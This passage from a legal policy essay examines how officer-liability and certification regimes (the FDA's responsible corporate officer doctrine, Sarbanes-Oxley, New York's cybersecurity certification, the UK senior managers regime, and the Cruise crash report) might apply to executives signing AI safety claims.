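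An officer can defend herself by showing that she was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. She must first produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that she had that power.

Courts have interpreted this defence narrowly. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), an officer of a food company blamed both mice, which had fled a newly ploughed field, and a janitor who had ignored instructions to keep them out. The appeals court rejected both excuses because the officer should have foreseen the problems.

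### The violation and the signature

The doctrine punishes an officer for the company's violation, whether or not she signed anything. Park's offence was that his company stored food where rodents could reach it. A signed certificate of cleanliness would have been useful evidence that he was responsible for sanitation, but he was guilty without one. If the warehouse is clean, an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate about it has not committed Park's offence, though she may have violated section 1001.

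The two overlap when the violation is itself a false statement. Employees of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, promoted it as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other pain medicines. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding for this. Three executives, Michael Friedman, Paul Goldenheim and Howard Udell, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. They admitted only that they had the authority to prevent or correct the false claims. Purdue's executives are a closer parallel to the CTO than Park is, because other people in their company made false safety claims about its product.

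The Act also prohibits submitting a required device report that is "false or misleading in any material respect". The misdemeanour does not require knowledge, so in principle an honest officer could be guilty if her staff sent the FDA a misleading malfunction report.

A seller who received a product in good faith does not face penalties for shipping it if the supplier signed a guaranty that it was not adulterated or misbranded. A similar rule for AI would help a company that builds a product on another developer's model and cannot inspect the original tests. It would also give the model's developer a reason to check carefully before signing.

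### Sentences and the due-process objection

A first offence without intent to defraud or mislead is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. An offence committed with that intent, or after an earlier conviction, is a felony with a maximum of three years. The Act limits the misdemeanour fine to $1,000, but a general sentencing law raises that limit to $100,000 for an individual if the offence caused no death.

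The sentences that courts have actually imposed for the misdemeanour vary widely:

| Officer | Violation | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dotterweich, 1940s | Misbranded and adulterated drugs | $1,500 fine, 60 days' probation |
| Greenbaum, 1940s | Adulterated eggs | 3 months in prison |
| Park, 1970s | Rodents in a food warehouse | $250 fine |
| Three Purdue executives, 2007 | False claims about OxyContin | $5,000 fine each, 3 years' probation, 400 hours of community service, repayment of $34.5 million in total |
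| Higgins, 2011 | Unauthorised tests of a bone cement on patients | 9 months in prison |
| Jack and Peter DeCoster, 2015 | Eggs contaminated with salmonella | 3 months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |

The last case produced the fullest debate about the fairness of imprisoning someone for a crime that requires no knowledge. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused an outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and manure piled to the rafters of one building. The company admitted bribing a government inspector, and investigators found that it had also lied to auditors. The DeCosters pleaded guilty as responsible officers but stated that they had not known the eggs were contaminated, and the government agreed that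 it had no evidence that any employee had known.

They argued that prison would violate the constitutional right to due process, because they had neither known of the contamination nor personally done anything wrong. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the appeals court upheld the sentences by 2 votes to 1. It gave two main answers:

- The law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation. It did not simply transfer their employees' guilt to them.
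- Congress can create a crime without a mental element if the penalty is relatively small and a conviction does not gravely damage the person's reputation. Three months was short, and a misdemeanour did not make them felons.

Judge Gruender, whose vote decided the case, agreed only because the trial judge had found that the DeCosters "knew or should have known" about the risks. He read *Park* as requiring negligence. Judge Beam dissented, pointing out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, and that federal rules did not require Quality Egg to test its eggs for salmonella until July 2010. The court later refused to rehear the case (Katten Muchin Rosenman, *DeCoster Rehearing Denied*).

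The decision therefore solidly supports imprisoning a careless officer, but gives much weaker support for imprisoning one who took every reasonable precaution, because only one of the three judges clearly left that possibility open. Beam's point about testing also matters for AI, where many safety tests are still voluntary. The trial judge faulted the DeCosters for failing to test, even though much of that failure came before the testing rule took effect.

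### Exclusion from health programmes

Purdue's executives were fined a combined $15,000, but their other penalties were much heavier. The court ordered them to give up $34.5 million. The government then barred them from federal health programmes, which meant that Medicare, Medicaid and similar programmes would not pay for anything they supplied. In practice, such a bar prevents a person from working for most companies that sell to those programmes. The company was also excluded for 25 years, according to HHS OIG, the health department's inspector general.

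The normal exclusion for this kind of misdemeanour is three years. The inspector general excluded the executives for 20 years, then cut the period to 15 because they had helped the authorities combat OxyContin abuse. An appeals board reduced it to 12.

The executives challenged their exclusion in *Friedman v. Sebelius* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), arguing that their misdemeanour did not "relate to" fraud because it required no dishonest state of mind. The court disagreed because the company's underlying conduct was fraudulent and the executives had been in a position to stop it. It also rejected their due-process argument, reasoning that exclusion is not a criminal punishment and that the government may refuse to do business with officers who failed to prevent a fraud against it.

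The executives did win on the length of the exclusion. Every comparable case the board cited involved either a felony or a Medicare fraud that led to prison, and the board had not explained why people convicted of a misdemeanour should be excluded for a similar period. The court sent the case back for a better explanation.

This is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in *DeCoster*, where the court accepted the prison sentences partly because the record showed no additional civil sanctions. An officer in the drug industry can face a modest criminal sentence followed by a much more damaging civil penalty, and each court can disregard the penalty imposed by the other. For an AI executive, the nearest equivalent would be a ban on working for federal contractors, which could matter a great deal at a company that sells models to the government.

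### Magellan's faulty lead tests

Magellan Diagnostics made devices that measure lead in blood. One of them, LeadCare II, performed more than half of US blood lead tests from 2013 to 2017. When laboratories used the devices on blood drawn from a vein, a malfunction could make the result too low, so a child with lead poisoning might appear healthy. Prosecutors said that three executives hid the problem and later misled customers and the FDA about when they discovered it, how often it happened and how dangerous it was. The prosecutors estimated that thousands of patients received results that were too low.

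The company pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay a $28.1 million fine, $10.9 million in forfeiture and at least $9.3 million to patients. The executives pleaded guilty in March 2025. *United States v. Winslow*, an article by Johnson, a former FDA lawyer, presents their cases as an application of *Park*. But the prosecutors did not need to rely on the executives' positions alone, because they charged felonies, which depend on what the executives knew and intended.

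The sentences came that autumn, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts' *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements* reports:

| Executive | Guilty plea | Maximum prison term | Sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amy Winslow, chief executive | Misbranding, one count | 3 years | One year of home detention, $10,000 fine |
| Hossein Maleknia, chief operating officer | Misbranding, two counts | 3 years per count | Nine months of home detention, $20,000 fine |
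| Reba Daoust, head of quality and regulatory affairs | False statements, one count | 5 years | One year of probation, half of it in home detention, $600 fine |

None of them went to prison, whereas the DeCosters did, even though their crime was a misdemeanour and they had not known about the contamination. The comparison proves little about either sentence, because the judges and the harm were different. But it suggests that a requirement to prove knowledge mostly affects whether an officer is convicted, and is a poor guide to how severely a judge will punish her.

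The person convicted of making false statements was the head of regulatory affairs, who dealt with the FDA. Her superiors pleaded guilty to selling the devices. A rule that requires a signature may similarly put the false-statement risk on a compliance manager, unless it specifies who must sign.

### The 2025 order on regulatory crimes

*Executive Order 14294* (White House, 2025), which President Trump signed on May 9, made it federal policy to disfavour criminal enforcement of regulations, especially for strict liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind. Under the order, agencies should consider civil penalties instead, and prosecutors should concentrate on people who knew that their conduct was unlawful.

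Much of the order arguably does not cover the offences in *Park* and *DeCoster*, because it defines a "criminal regulatory offense" as a federal regulation that carries a criminal penalty, and those offences come from the Act itself. The order also cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, and a later president could revoke it. Two law firms' commentaries nevertheless treated the order as a threat to the responsible officer doctrine. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) called it a significant policy shift with particular implications for food and drug law, and Subject to Inquiry (2025), a legal blog, also named the Act among the statutes affected.

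The agencies have since published the inventories that the order requires. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, counted 26 regulatory offences in May 2026. HHS (2026) lists seven strict-liability offences that the FDA enforces. The department has kept them but promises to evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate".

In its report, the Department of Justice (2026) set out four factors it will consider before prosecuting a regulatory offence: the harm or risk, the accused's potential gain, her specialised knowledge, and evidence that she knew the rule or knew she was breaking the law. The last factor would favour a CTO who signed in good faith, but the third would count against her because she is an expert in the field.

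Enforcement since the order has been mixed. Reason reported that in 2025 the Justice Department took a mountain runner to trial for using a closed trail, even though the National Park Service had withdrawn its referral in light of the order. In a 2026 air pollution case described by the law firm Reed Smith, prosecutors charged defendants who had allegedly moved illegal incineration to weekends and holidays to avoid inspectors. Prosecutors still target deliberate concealment like Magellan's, but they are probably less likely than in 2015 to charge an officer who knew nothing of the violation.

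### Applying the doctrine to an AI company

The responsible corporate officer doctrine already applies to companies that sell diagnostic software, because their product is a medical device. If such a company ships a misbranded version, prosecutors can charge its chief executive even if she left regulatory matters to others. The doctrine usually doesn't apply to a developer of general-purpose models unless it markets a model for a medical use. Extending the doctrine to catastrophic risk would require deciding what counts as a violation and who could have prevented it.

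#### The violation

The food cases were relatively easy to prove because a laboratory can detect salmonella and an inspector can see rats. The closest AI equivalent would be releasing a model version without running a required test on it. Investigators could establish this from test logs, much as they could check sentence (A).

Making it a crime to release a model with an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk would be much harder to defend. Experts disagree about sentence (C), so an officer could work carefully and still not know she had committed a crime until a jury convicted her. *Park* assumes that an officer can take the care that society may reasonably expect of her, but for many AI risks there is no agreement on how much care that is.

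A third possibility is to treat a materially misleading transparency report like a misleading drug label. This would cover the twelfth test. But it would also make honest reporting errors criminal, and companies might respond by publishing as little as the law allows.

The law would also have to specify the required tests. If the violation were only a failure to follow the developer's own framework, developers could reduce their officers' risk of liability by making the framework vague.

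#### Who could have prevented it

More than one person can be responsible. The chief executive can usually stop a release, and so can a CTO with authority over testing. The head of evaluations may be able to recommend a delay but not order one. The engineer who wrote the ticket probably had the least power of the four, despite knowing the most.

Suppose the company skipped the twelfth test and the memo about it never reached the CTO. She would not be guilty of any of the crimes discussed earlier that require knowledge. Under an AI version of *Park*, a jury could convict her because she had the authority to ask for the test logs and hold the release until she received them. On Gruender's reading, prosecutors would also have to show that a reasonable CTO would have looked beyond the summary table.

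She would have a better defence if she had asked to delay the release and the chief executive had overruled her. Evidence of her objection would then help show that she was powerless and help convict him. A company could not protect its leaders by giving a junior employee the title of "responsible officer", because the test depends on actual authority.

#### Whether the offence exists

A legislature would have to create the offence first. Before *Dotterweich*, Congress had made it a crime for "any person" to ship adulterated drugs, and the justices disagreed only about whether that covered an officer who had not taken part. Justice Murphy, dissenting, objected that "Congress alone has the power to define a crime and to specify the offenders".

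The state AI laws impose only civil penalties for false safety statements, and the crime in the FRONTIER bill requires a wilful violation. An officer who did not know of the violation would therefore not be guilty of a crime under any of them.

Courts have sometimes used the doctrine in civil cases. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a California appeals court held company officers liable for civil penalties over a leaking underground fuel tank. A similar argument would be harder to make under SB 53 because its penalty clause names only the developer.

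A legislature could apply such an offence to any officer with the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation. After *DeCoster*, the offence would be less vulnerable to constitutional challenge if it required negligence and carried a maximum sentence of one year. The 2025 order would not prevent Congress from passing it, and the order's exception for national-security laws might cover an offence aimed at biological weapons. States could also create the offence, since the order binds only federal agencies, but the FRONTIER bill could block them if it became law.

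## Finance: executives who sign for their firm's controls

Food and drug law can punish an officer who signed nothing, whereas US securities law starts with a signed certification. In July 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires two executives to personally certify their company's financial reports. Anyone drafting a certification for AI executives is likely to look at the Act, which has more than twenty years of results to examine.

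### The two Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer of every company that files regular reports with the SEC to each certify every quarterly and annual report. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, they certify both the report and the company's internal controls. These controls are the procedures that keep the company's records accurate, such as a rule that two people must approve a large payment.

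Each officer certifies that she has reviewed the report. She also certifies, "based on" her knowledge, that the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing needed to keep it from being misleading, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition.

On the controls, the officers certify that they:

- are responsible for the controls and designed them so that material information reaches them
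- evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report, and included their conclusions in it
- told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls, even if the amounts were small.

The two halves would apply to the CTO differently. If she knew that the twelfth test ran on an older version, sentence (A), "the tests in our framework were run before release", would violate the ban on misleading omissions. If she had seen only the twelve ticks, her certification of the report would be true. Her statement about the controls could still be challenged, because the company's procedures turned the warning in the engineer's ticket into a tick before it reached her. One such failure would not prove the statement false, since she certifies that she designed and evaluated the controls,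 not that they always work, but an investigator would ask to see the evaluation.

The SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies’ Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), which implemented section 302, extended the certification of controls beyond accounting. It introduced "disclosure controls and procedures", which cover all the information a company must include in its reports. So if a listed AI developer discusses catastrophic risk in its annual report, its chief executive and chief financial officer already certify that passage, but its chief technology officer, who probably knows more about the subject, does not.

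Section 906, the criminal provision, requires the same two officers to state in writing that the report "fully complies" with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If she does so "willfully", the maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million. The statute does not define the difference between knowing and willful certification, but the higher penalty is probably for officers who also knew they were breaking the law.

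Even the lower maximum is twice the five years for federal perjury.

### Layers of sign-off

The finance chief of a large company cannot check every ledger, so most companies use sub-certifications, though the Act does not require them. Other employees sign statements that support those signed by the two top executives.

EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports a survey of 102 companies, of which 92% had a sub-certification process. Half collected signatures from 11 to 30 people each quarter, and one in four collected them from 51 or more. Most sent out the forms after the quarter ended and allowed two weeks or less to return them.

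The survey gives some reason to doubt that these forms reveal problems. About two-thirds of the companies sent everyone the same questions, and only 3% required the people who signed to take recurring training. Many said the process had rarely or never identified a concern. Their reports may have been sound, or people may have signed without much thought, but a survey of this kind cannot show which.

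The seniority of the people who sign may be a bigger problem. Among the companies surveyed, 71% collected sub-certifications from other top executives, but only 20% collected them from director-level staff and 9% from managers. In an AI company that followed the same practice, the head of evaluations might sign a form for the CTO, but the engineer who wrote the ticket would not be asked to.

Sub-certifications also protect senior executives. Lynn (2022), a securities lawyer who had worked at the SEC, explains in *One More Anniversary* that they are evidence of an executive's state of mind, since it is harder to prove that she knew a report was wrong if her staff had told her in writing that it was right. More specific forms protect her better. Lynn acknowledges that critics see the practice as a way to pass responsibility to subordinates, and he advises companies to plan for an employee who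 refuses to sign.

A refusal to sign might be the system's most useful result. If the head of evaluations declined to sign for the twelfth test, the CTO would have a reason to ask why, and would find it hard to claim later that nothing had seemed wrong. The head of evaluations could much more easily sign a general statement that he had "complied with applicable controls". A better form would require him to state which model version each test ran on.

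### Scrushy's acquittal

Richard Scrushy, the founder of HealthSouth, an Alabama hospital chain, was the first chief executive to face trial for false certification. Prosecutors accused him of directing a $2.7 billion accounting fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, charged him with false certification along with conspiracy, several kinds of fraud, false statements and money laundering.

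By the time of Scrushy's trial, two former HealthSouth executives had pleaded guilty to charges that included certification offences. Five of the company's former finance chiefs testified against him. His lawyers argued that these executives had committed the fraud without telling him. On June 28, 2005, the jury acquitted him of all 36 counts (CNN/Money, 2005).

Lawyers interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* did not think the verdict showed a defect in section 906. The certification charge, like the fraud charges, depended on whether Scrushy knew the accounts were false. The jurors were not convinced that he did, so they could not convict him of false certification either. One lawyer also blamed the number of charges, because the jury had to work through a 37-page verdict form.

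Four years later, an Alabama judge hearing a shareholder suit without a jury found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion. The different standards of proof could explain the different results, although the evidence and the decision-maker also differed.

Because he had signed, Scrushy could not say that the financial reports were someone else's responsibility. He could still say that he had believed them, which is a defence under a certification law that requires knowledge. An AI law modelled on section 906 would leave the same defence open to the CTO with her twelve ticks.

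### How often the threat is carried out

Prosecutors have rarely used section 906. Insurance Journal reported in 2012, ten years after the Act, that only a handful of people had faced criminal charges for false certification. It attributed this to companies insulating their top officers from blame and to prosecutors preferring fraud charges they had often used before. Plourd, a journalist at CFO magazine, reported that a federal task force on corporate fraud convicted 1,236 people, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Only three finance chiefs were convicted of violating Sarbanes-Oxley directly.

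A prosecutor who can prove that an executive knew the accounts were false can usually prove fraud as well, so the certification charge adds little. The Act could also have deterred frauds, which conviction figures cannot measure. These figures therefore do not show that the Act failed, but they suggest that a new crime of false AI safety certification would rarely be the main charge where fraud or false-statement law already applies. It would matter more where those laws leave gaps, such as for transparency reports that a developer publishes on its own website.

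A false-certification charge can also fail when the reporting rule is so ambiguous that prosecutors cannot prove the certified report was false. In *United States v. Harra* (2021), the Third Circuit case about Wilmington Trust's overdue loans, the bank's finance chief, David Gibson, faced extra counts for false certification because of his position. According to Paul Hastings, the law firm that defended him, the court reversed all his convictions.

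The SEC, which can bring only civil cases, has used the certification rules more often. By 2012 it had invoked them in over 200 cases, or about 20 a year, but the pace has since dropped. *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) found almost no section 302 cases against executives of the large US companies in the S&P 500. Their summary of the paper on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) counts fewer than two dozen cases from 2020 to 2024, or under five a year. In fiscal year 2023 alone, the SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds.

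Nearly all the certification claims were added to fraud cases. In more than twenty years, the SEC had apparently brought only one case based solely on a knowingly false certification, and none based solely on a careless one. Steinberg and Steinberg call this a deliberate policy choice and argue that the SEC is neglecting easy cases, since in their view section 302 covers negligence.

The SEC might reply that the law on negligence is less clear than they suggest. In *SEC v. Jensen* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court considered certifications signed by Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve, the former chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, a California water treatment company. The SEC alleged that the company had reported revenue it had not earned. The court held that the SEC can sue over a false certification, not just a missing one, and added that officers need a sufficient basis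 for believing what they sign. But as JD Supra explains, the majority declined to decide what state of mind a violation requires, and a concurring judge would have required at least recklessness.

A legislature writing an AI certification requirement could state in one sentence whether carelessness is enough to make the signing officer liable. If it doesn't, the CTO who only glanced at the twelve ticked boxes before signing could face years of litigation over that question.

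### Repaying bonuses without personal fault

*Jensen* is better known for its ruling on section 304 of the Act, which applies whether or not an officer signed a false certification. If a company has to restate its accounts because misconduct led to a material breach of the reporting rules, its chief executive and finance chief must repay to the company any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received from it in the 12 months after it first issued the faulty accounts. They must also repay any profit from selling its shares in that period.

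The Ninth Circuit held that an officer can owe the money under section 304 without having done anything wrong, because the statute refers to misconduct by the company. It rejected Jensen and Tekulve's argument that the section applied only if the officers themselves had committed the misconduct. The court reasoned that the section's purpose was to stop executives from profiting from false accounts, whoever had falsified them.

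The SEC has used this power against executives it did not accuse of fraud. ACFE Insights' *20 Years After Sarbanes-Oxley* describes the SEC's 2022 case against Synchronoss, a software company that paid a $12.5 million penalty for accounting fraud. The SEC did not charge the former chief executive over the fraud but still made him reimburse the company.

The company cannot easily reimburse executives for pay they have to return. In *Cohen v. Viray* (2010), another federal appeals court rejected a settlement in which a company would have indemnified two executives against repayment under section 304, because that would have defeated the section's purpose. Since 2023, stock exchange rules have also required listed companies to recover excess incentive pay after a restatement, again without proof of fault. These rules cover more executives than section 304 does and forbid the company to indemnify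 them.

The company or its insurer ultimately pays most of the other financial penalties that officers face, so this is an unusually direct way to take an innocent or careless officer's own money. It is also milder than the responsible officer doctrine, because the officer gets no criminal record and loses only pay that she might not have earned if the accounts had been right.

Suppose the CTO receives a $2 million bonus when the model launches, and the company later admits that its transparency report was wrong about the twelfth test. An AI version of section 304 could require her to repay the bonus without a trial over what she knew. Legislators would have to define what triggers repayment, which in accounting law is a restatement. If correcting a transparency report triggered repayment but remained voluntary, as it generally is under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, executives would have a good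 financial reason not to make corrections.

### New York's cybersecurity certification

New York's Department of Financial Services regulates the state's banks, insurers and many other financial firms. It will also house the AI office created by the RAISE Act. Since 2017 the department has required the firms it regulates to protect their computer systems and to file an annual statement on whether they followed the rules.

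The original version allowed little room for honesty about small problems. A firm that discovered any area of non-compliance could not certify for that year, however minor the problem and however quickly it fixed it, as JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* explains. Amendments in 2023 gave firms a choice between two filings, due each April 15:

- a certification that the firm materially complied with the rules during the previous year
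- an acknowledgement that it did not, which must identify each section it failed to meet, describe how far it fell short, and give a timetable for fixing the problem or confirm that it has done so.

The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign either filing, under the rule reproduced in myctrl.tools' *500.17(b)(2)*. If the firm has no chief information security officer, the senior officer who runs the cybersecurity programme signs instead. The rule combines two approaches from California, where the signer was determined by rank under SB 1047 and is determined by knowledge under the state's privacy rules. New York requires signatures from both the person who can pay for a fix and the person most likely to know that one is needed. The arrangement works less well in small firms, where one person may hold both positions. Big I New York's *The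 Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for insurance agents, advises such a person to sign in both spaces.

The firm must have documents to support its filing and keep them for five years. The department can then check the signed filing against them, much as SB 1047's final text would have allowed California's attorney general to do.

The department has penalised firms for false certifications. In April 2021 National Securities Corporation, which sold insurance and investments, agreed to pay $3 million. It had failed to report two of the four cybersecurity breaches it suffered between 2018 and 2020. It had also certified that it complied with the rules in 2019, although it had not fully introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password) or an approved alternative. The settlement covered all these violations, so the penalty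 for the false certification alone is unclear.

The company paid, not the person who signed. The *NYDFS Refresher Series* from Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on the rules, warns that the signer could also be personally liable for a false statement to the department.

This rule would suit AI frameworks better than Sarbanes-Oxley in one respect, because it lets an officer report a failure to comply. Under a rule like Sarbanes-Oxley, a CTO who knows about the twelfth test and has to certify sentence (B), "we complied with our framework", can only sign a false statement or refuse and delay the filing. Under New York's model, she could acknowledge that one test ran on a version from three weeks earlier and say when the company would repeat it. The department would learn about the problem, and she would not have to risk her job to avoid signing a false statement.

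The acknowledgement gives a regulator written evidence of a violation, so some firms will be tempted to decide that a problem was not "material" and certify anyway. An AI office could reduce the temptation by penalising a false certification much more heavily than an admitted failure.

The department's experience will not transfer completely. The department licenses many of the firms that file these statements, so they have good reason to keep its trust, but AI developers do not need a licence from it. Cybersecurity rules also specify controls in some detail, such as multi-factor authentication, while the RAISE Act mostly leaves developers to write their own controls.

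### The UK's senior managers regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers could avoid blame by showing that responsibility had been shared or that nobody had told them about a problem. The result was the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and was later extended to insurers and most other financial firms.

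The regime assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, must approve people before they take the most senior roles. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together, so that a regulator can find gaps.

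If the firm then breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager responsible for that area. It must show that she did not take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally planned to make the manager prove that she had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the plan in 2016 after objections that it was unfair.

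This is close to Judge Gruender's reading of *Park*, with a regulator's fine or ban in place of a criminal conviction. The map also shows in advance who has the power to prevent a violation, which US courts have to work out afterwards. At an AI company, it might show that the CTO was responsible for testing and the chief executive for the release decision. If nobody's statement mentioned checking that tests ran on the final model, the gap would be visible before the filing.

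"Certification" in the regime's name refers to people, not reports. Firms must certify each year that employees in certain roles below senior manager are fit to do their jobs.

The government is now reducing the regime's burden on firms. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to move the yearly certification of staff out of legislation and into regulators' rules, and to cut the number of roles that need approval in advance. The FCA and PRA proposed changes to their own rules at the same time, including giving firms longer to seek approval for a temporary replacement when a senior manager leaves. The stated aim was to halve the regime's administrative cost. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps, which suggests complaints about the regime were more about paperwork and delays than personal responsibility.

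#### Carlos Abarca and the bank that was not ready

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved the records of its 5.2 million customers to a new computer system. The data transferred successfully, but the system failed immediately. Customers could not use their accounts reliably online, by phone or in branches, and the bank did not return to normal until December. TSB paid £32.7 million in compensation, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined it £48.65 million.

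Four months later the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling. TSB had relied on SABIS, an IT company owned by its Spanish parent, to build and run the system, and SABIS depended on many subcontractors. The PRA found that Abarca had not made sure that TSB properly reassessed SABIS's ability to do the work as the project changed, or obtained enough assurance that SABIS was ready. He had relied on a written confirmation from SABIS, but it rested on assurances from subcontractors, some of whom had only said what they expected to do.

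His mistake was to accept a reassuring document without asking enough questions, as the CTO did when she accepted the summary table. The PRA did not accuse him of lying, and the US false-statement crimes would probably not have covered him.

Abarca's fine was about 0.17% of the bank's. British rules do not allow a firm to pay a regulator's fine for an employee, or allow anyone to insure against one, so he had to pay it himself. The fine is one of very few penalties imposed on senior managers for failing to take reasonable steps. Such cases may be difficult for regulators because they have to reconstruct what a sensible manager would have done years earlier, and Abarca was fined five years after the failure.

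The case is useful for AI developers because it concerns a release decision. A CTO could meet a similar standard by asking for the test logs, checking the version numbers, and treating "we expect to finish the test by Friday" as a sign that the test has not been run.

#### Jes Staley and the letter he did not write

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays, another British bank, in December 2015. In August 2019 the FCA asked the bank about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Barclays replied in October with a letter that other people drafted, Staley approved and the bank's chairman signed. The letter said that Staley did not have a close relationship with Epstein and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank.

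But emails that the FCA later obtained showed that Staley had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, and that the two had been in contact in the days before Barclays announced his appointment in October 2015. In 2023 the FCA accused Staley of recklessly approving a misleading letter, and decided to fine him £1.8 million and ban him from senior roles in financial services. Staley challenged the decision, but in June 2025 the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, upheld the ban and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

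Staley had approved the letter but had not signed it or certified anything. The regime's conduct rules still applied to it, and they require senior managers to act with integrity and be open with their regulators. These duties cover misleading statements as well as false ones, so Staley could not rely on literal truth, as Samuel Bronston had, even if "close" or "well before" were read generously.

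His largest financial loss came from his employer, Barclays, which said he would lose bonuses and share awards worth £17.8 million, about sixteen times the final fine.

He misled the regulator about facts concerning himself. He did not need test logs or sub-certifications to know whom he had written to, so recklessness was much easier to show than it would be for a CTO who misdescribes the work of a hundred engineers. A similar duty could still work for AI. If the CTO approved a letter telling New York's AI office that testing was complete, the duty would apply to her even though the chief executive signed the letter. The RAISE Act's own ban on false statements would penalise only the company.

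A ban would be harder to copy for AI companies. The FCA can bar people from senior roles in finance because those roles require its approval, but nobody needs a government's approval to become CTO of an AI company.

### What the executives vouch for

| Rule | Who is responsible | What she certifies or must do | When she is personally liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 302 | Chief executive, finance chief | The report is accurate as far as she knows, and she has evaluated the controls | False certification; the Ninth Circuit left the state of mind open |
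| Sarbanes-Oxley section 906 | Chief executive, finance chief | The report complies with the law and fairly presents the finances | She knew it did not |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 304 | Chief executive, finance chief | Nothing | Misconduct at the company led to a restatement |
| New York cybersecurity rule | Highest-ranking executive, security chief | The firm materially complied, or where it did not | Possibly for a false statement |
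| UK senior managers regime | Approved senior managers | Take reasonable steps in her area and be open with regulators | She did not |

These rules cover accounts for a period that has ended, whether the firm complied with requirements, and the care a manager took. None requires an executive to certify that her bank will not fail or be hacked. The closest thing to a certified outcome is the Sarbanes-Oxley statement that the accounts "fairly present" the company's finances. That statement involves judgement, for example about which debts customers will pay, but accountants have detailed standards for making that judgement and auditors check it every year.

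Sentence (C), "the model poses no unreasonable catastrophic risk", has no such standards to support it, and sentence (D), "our safeguards will prevent misuse", resembles a promise that a bank will never be robbed. Financial regulation is a better model for the steps that lead up to these claims than for the claims themselves. A version of section 302 for the CTO might require her to certify that she is responsible for the testing programme, that it is designed to alert her to skipped, failed and outdated tests, and that she checked within the past 90 days whether it does.

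She could sign that truthfully and still release a dangerous model if the tests themselves were poor. But to check the programme, she would have to trace some of the ticks back to the records, and if she traced the twelfth, she would find the engineer's ticket.

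## Self-driving vehicles: false safety reports and the named individual

Some regulators already license driverless cars, which are AI systems. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), has admitted giving a regulator a false report about its car's behaviour. It accepted responsibility for the crime in November 2024, and prosecutors charged nobody else. The UK has passed a law that could send one named person to prison for a similar report.

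### The Cruise crash and what the report left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Federal rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The prosecutors' press release, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), describes what the company told the agency:

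- The next morning, employees described the crash in a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing.
- That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging. NHTSA had asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details".
- The same day, Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video that showed the dragging.
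- Ten days after the crash, Cruise filed another report and still did not correct its account.

The omission made the written report inaccurate because NHTSA had asked what happened after the impact. If the agency had asked only whether there had been a collision, Cruise could have argued that its answer was literally true, as Samuel Bronston did about his Swiss bank account. An AI regulator could apply this lesson to sentence (A), "the tests in our framework were run before release", by also asking which model version each test ran on. The company could not then leave out the problem with the twelfth test without giving a false or incomplete answer.

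Sending the video did not cure the false report. NHTSA had accurate evidence within a day, but someone there had to watch the footage and notice that it contradicted the written account. Similarly, attaching thousands of pages of accurate test logs might not cure an AI developer's misleading summary.

### What it cost Cruise and its executives

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023. It considered the cars unsafe and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide.

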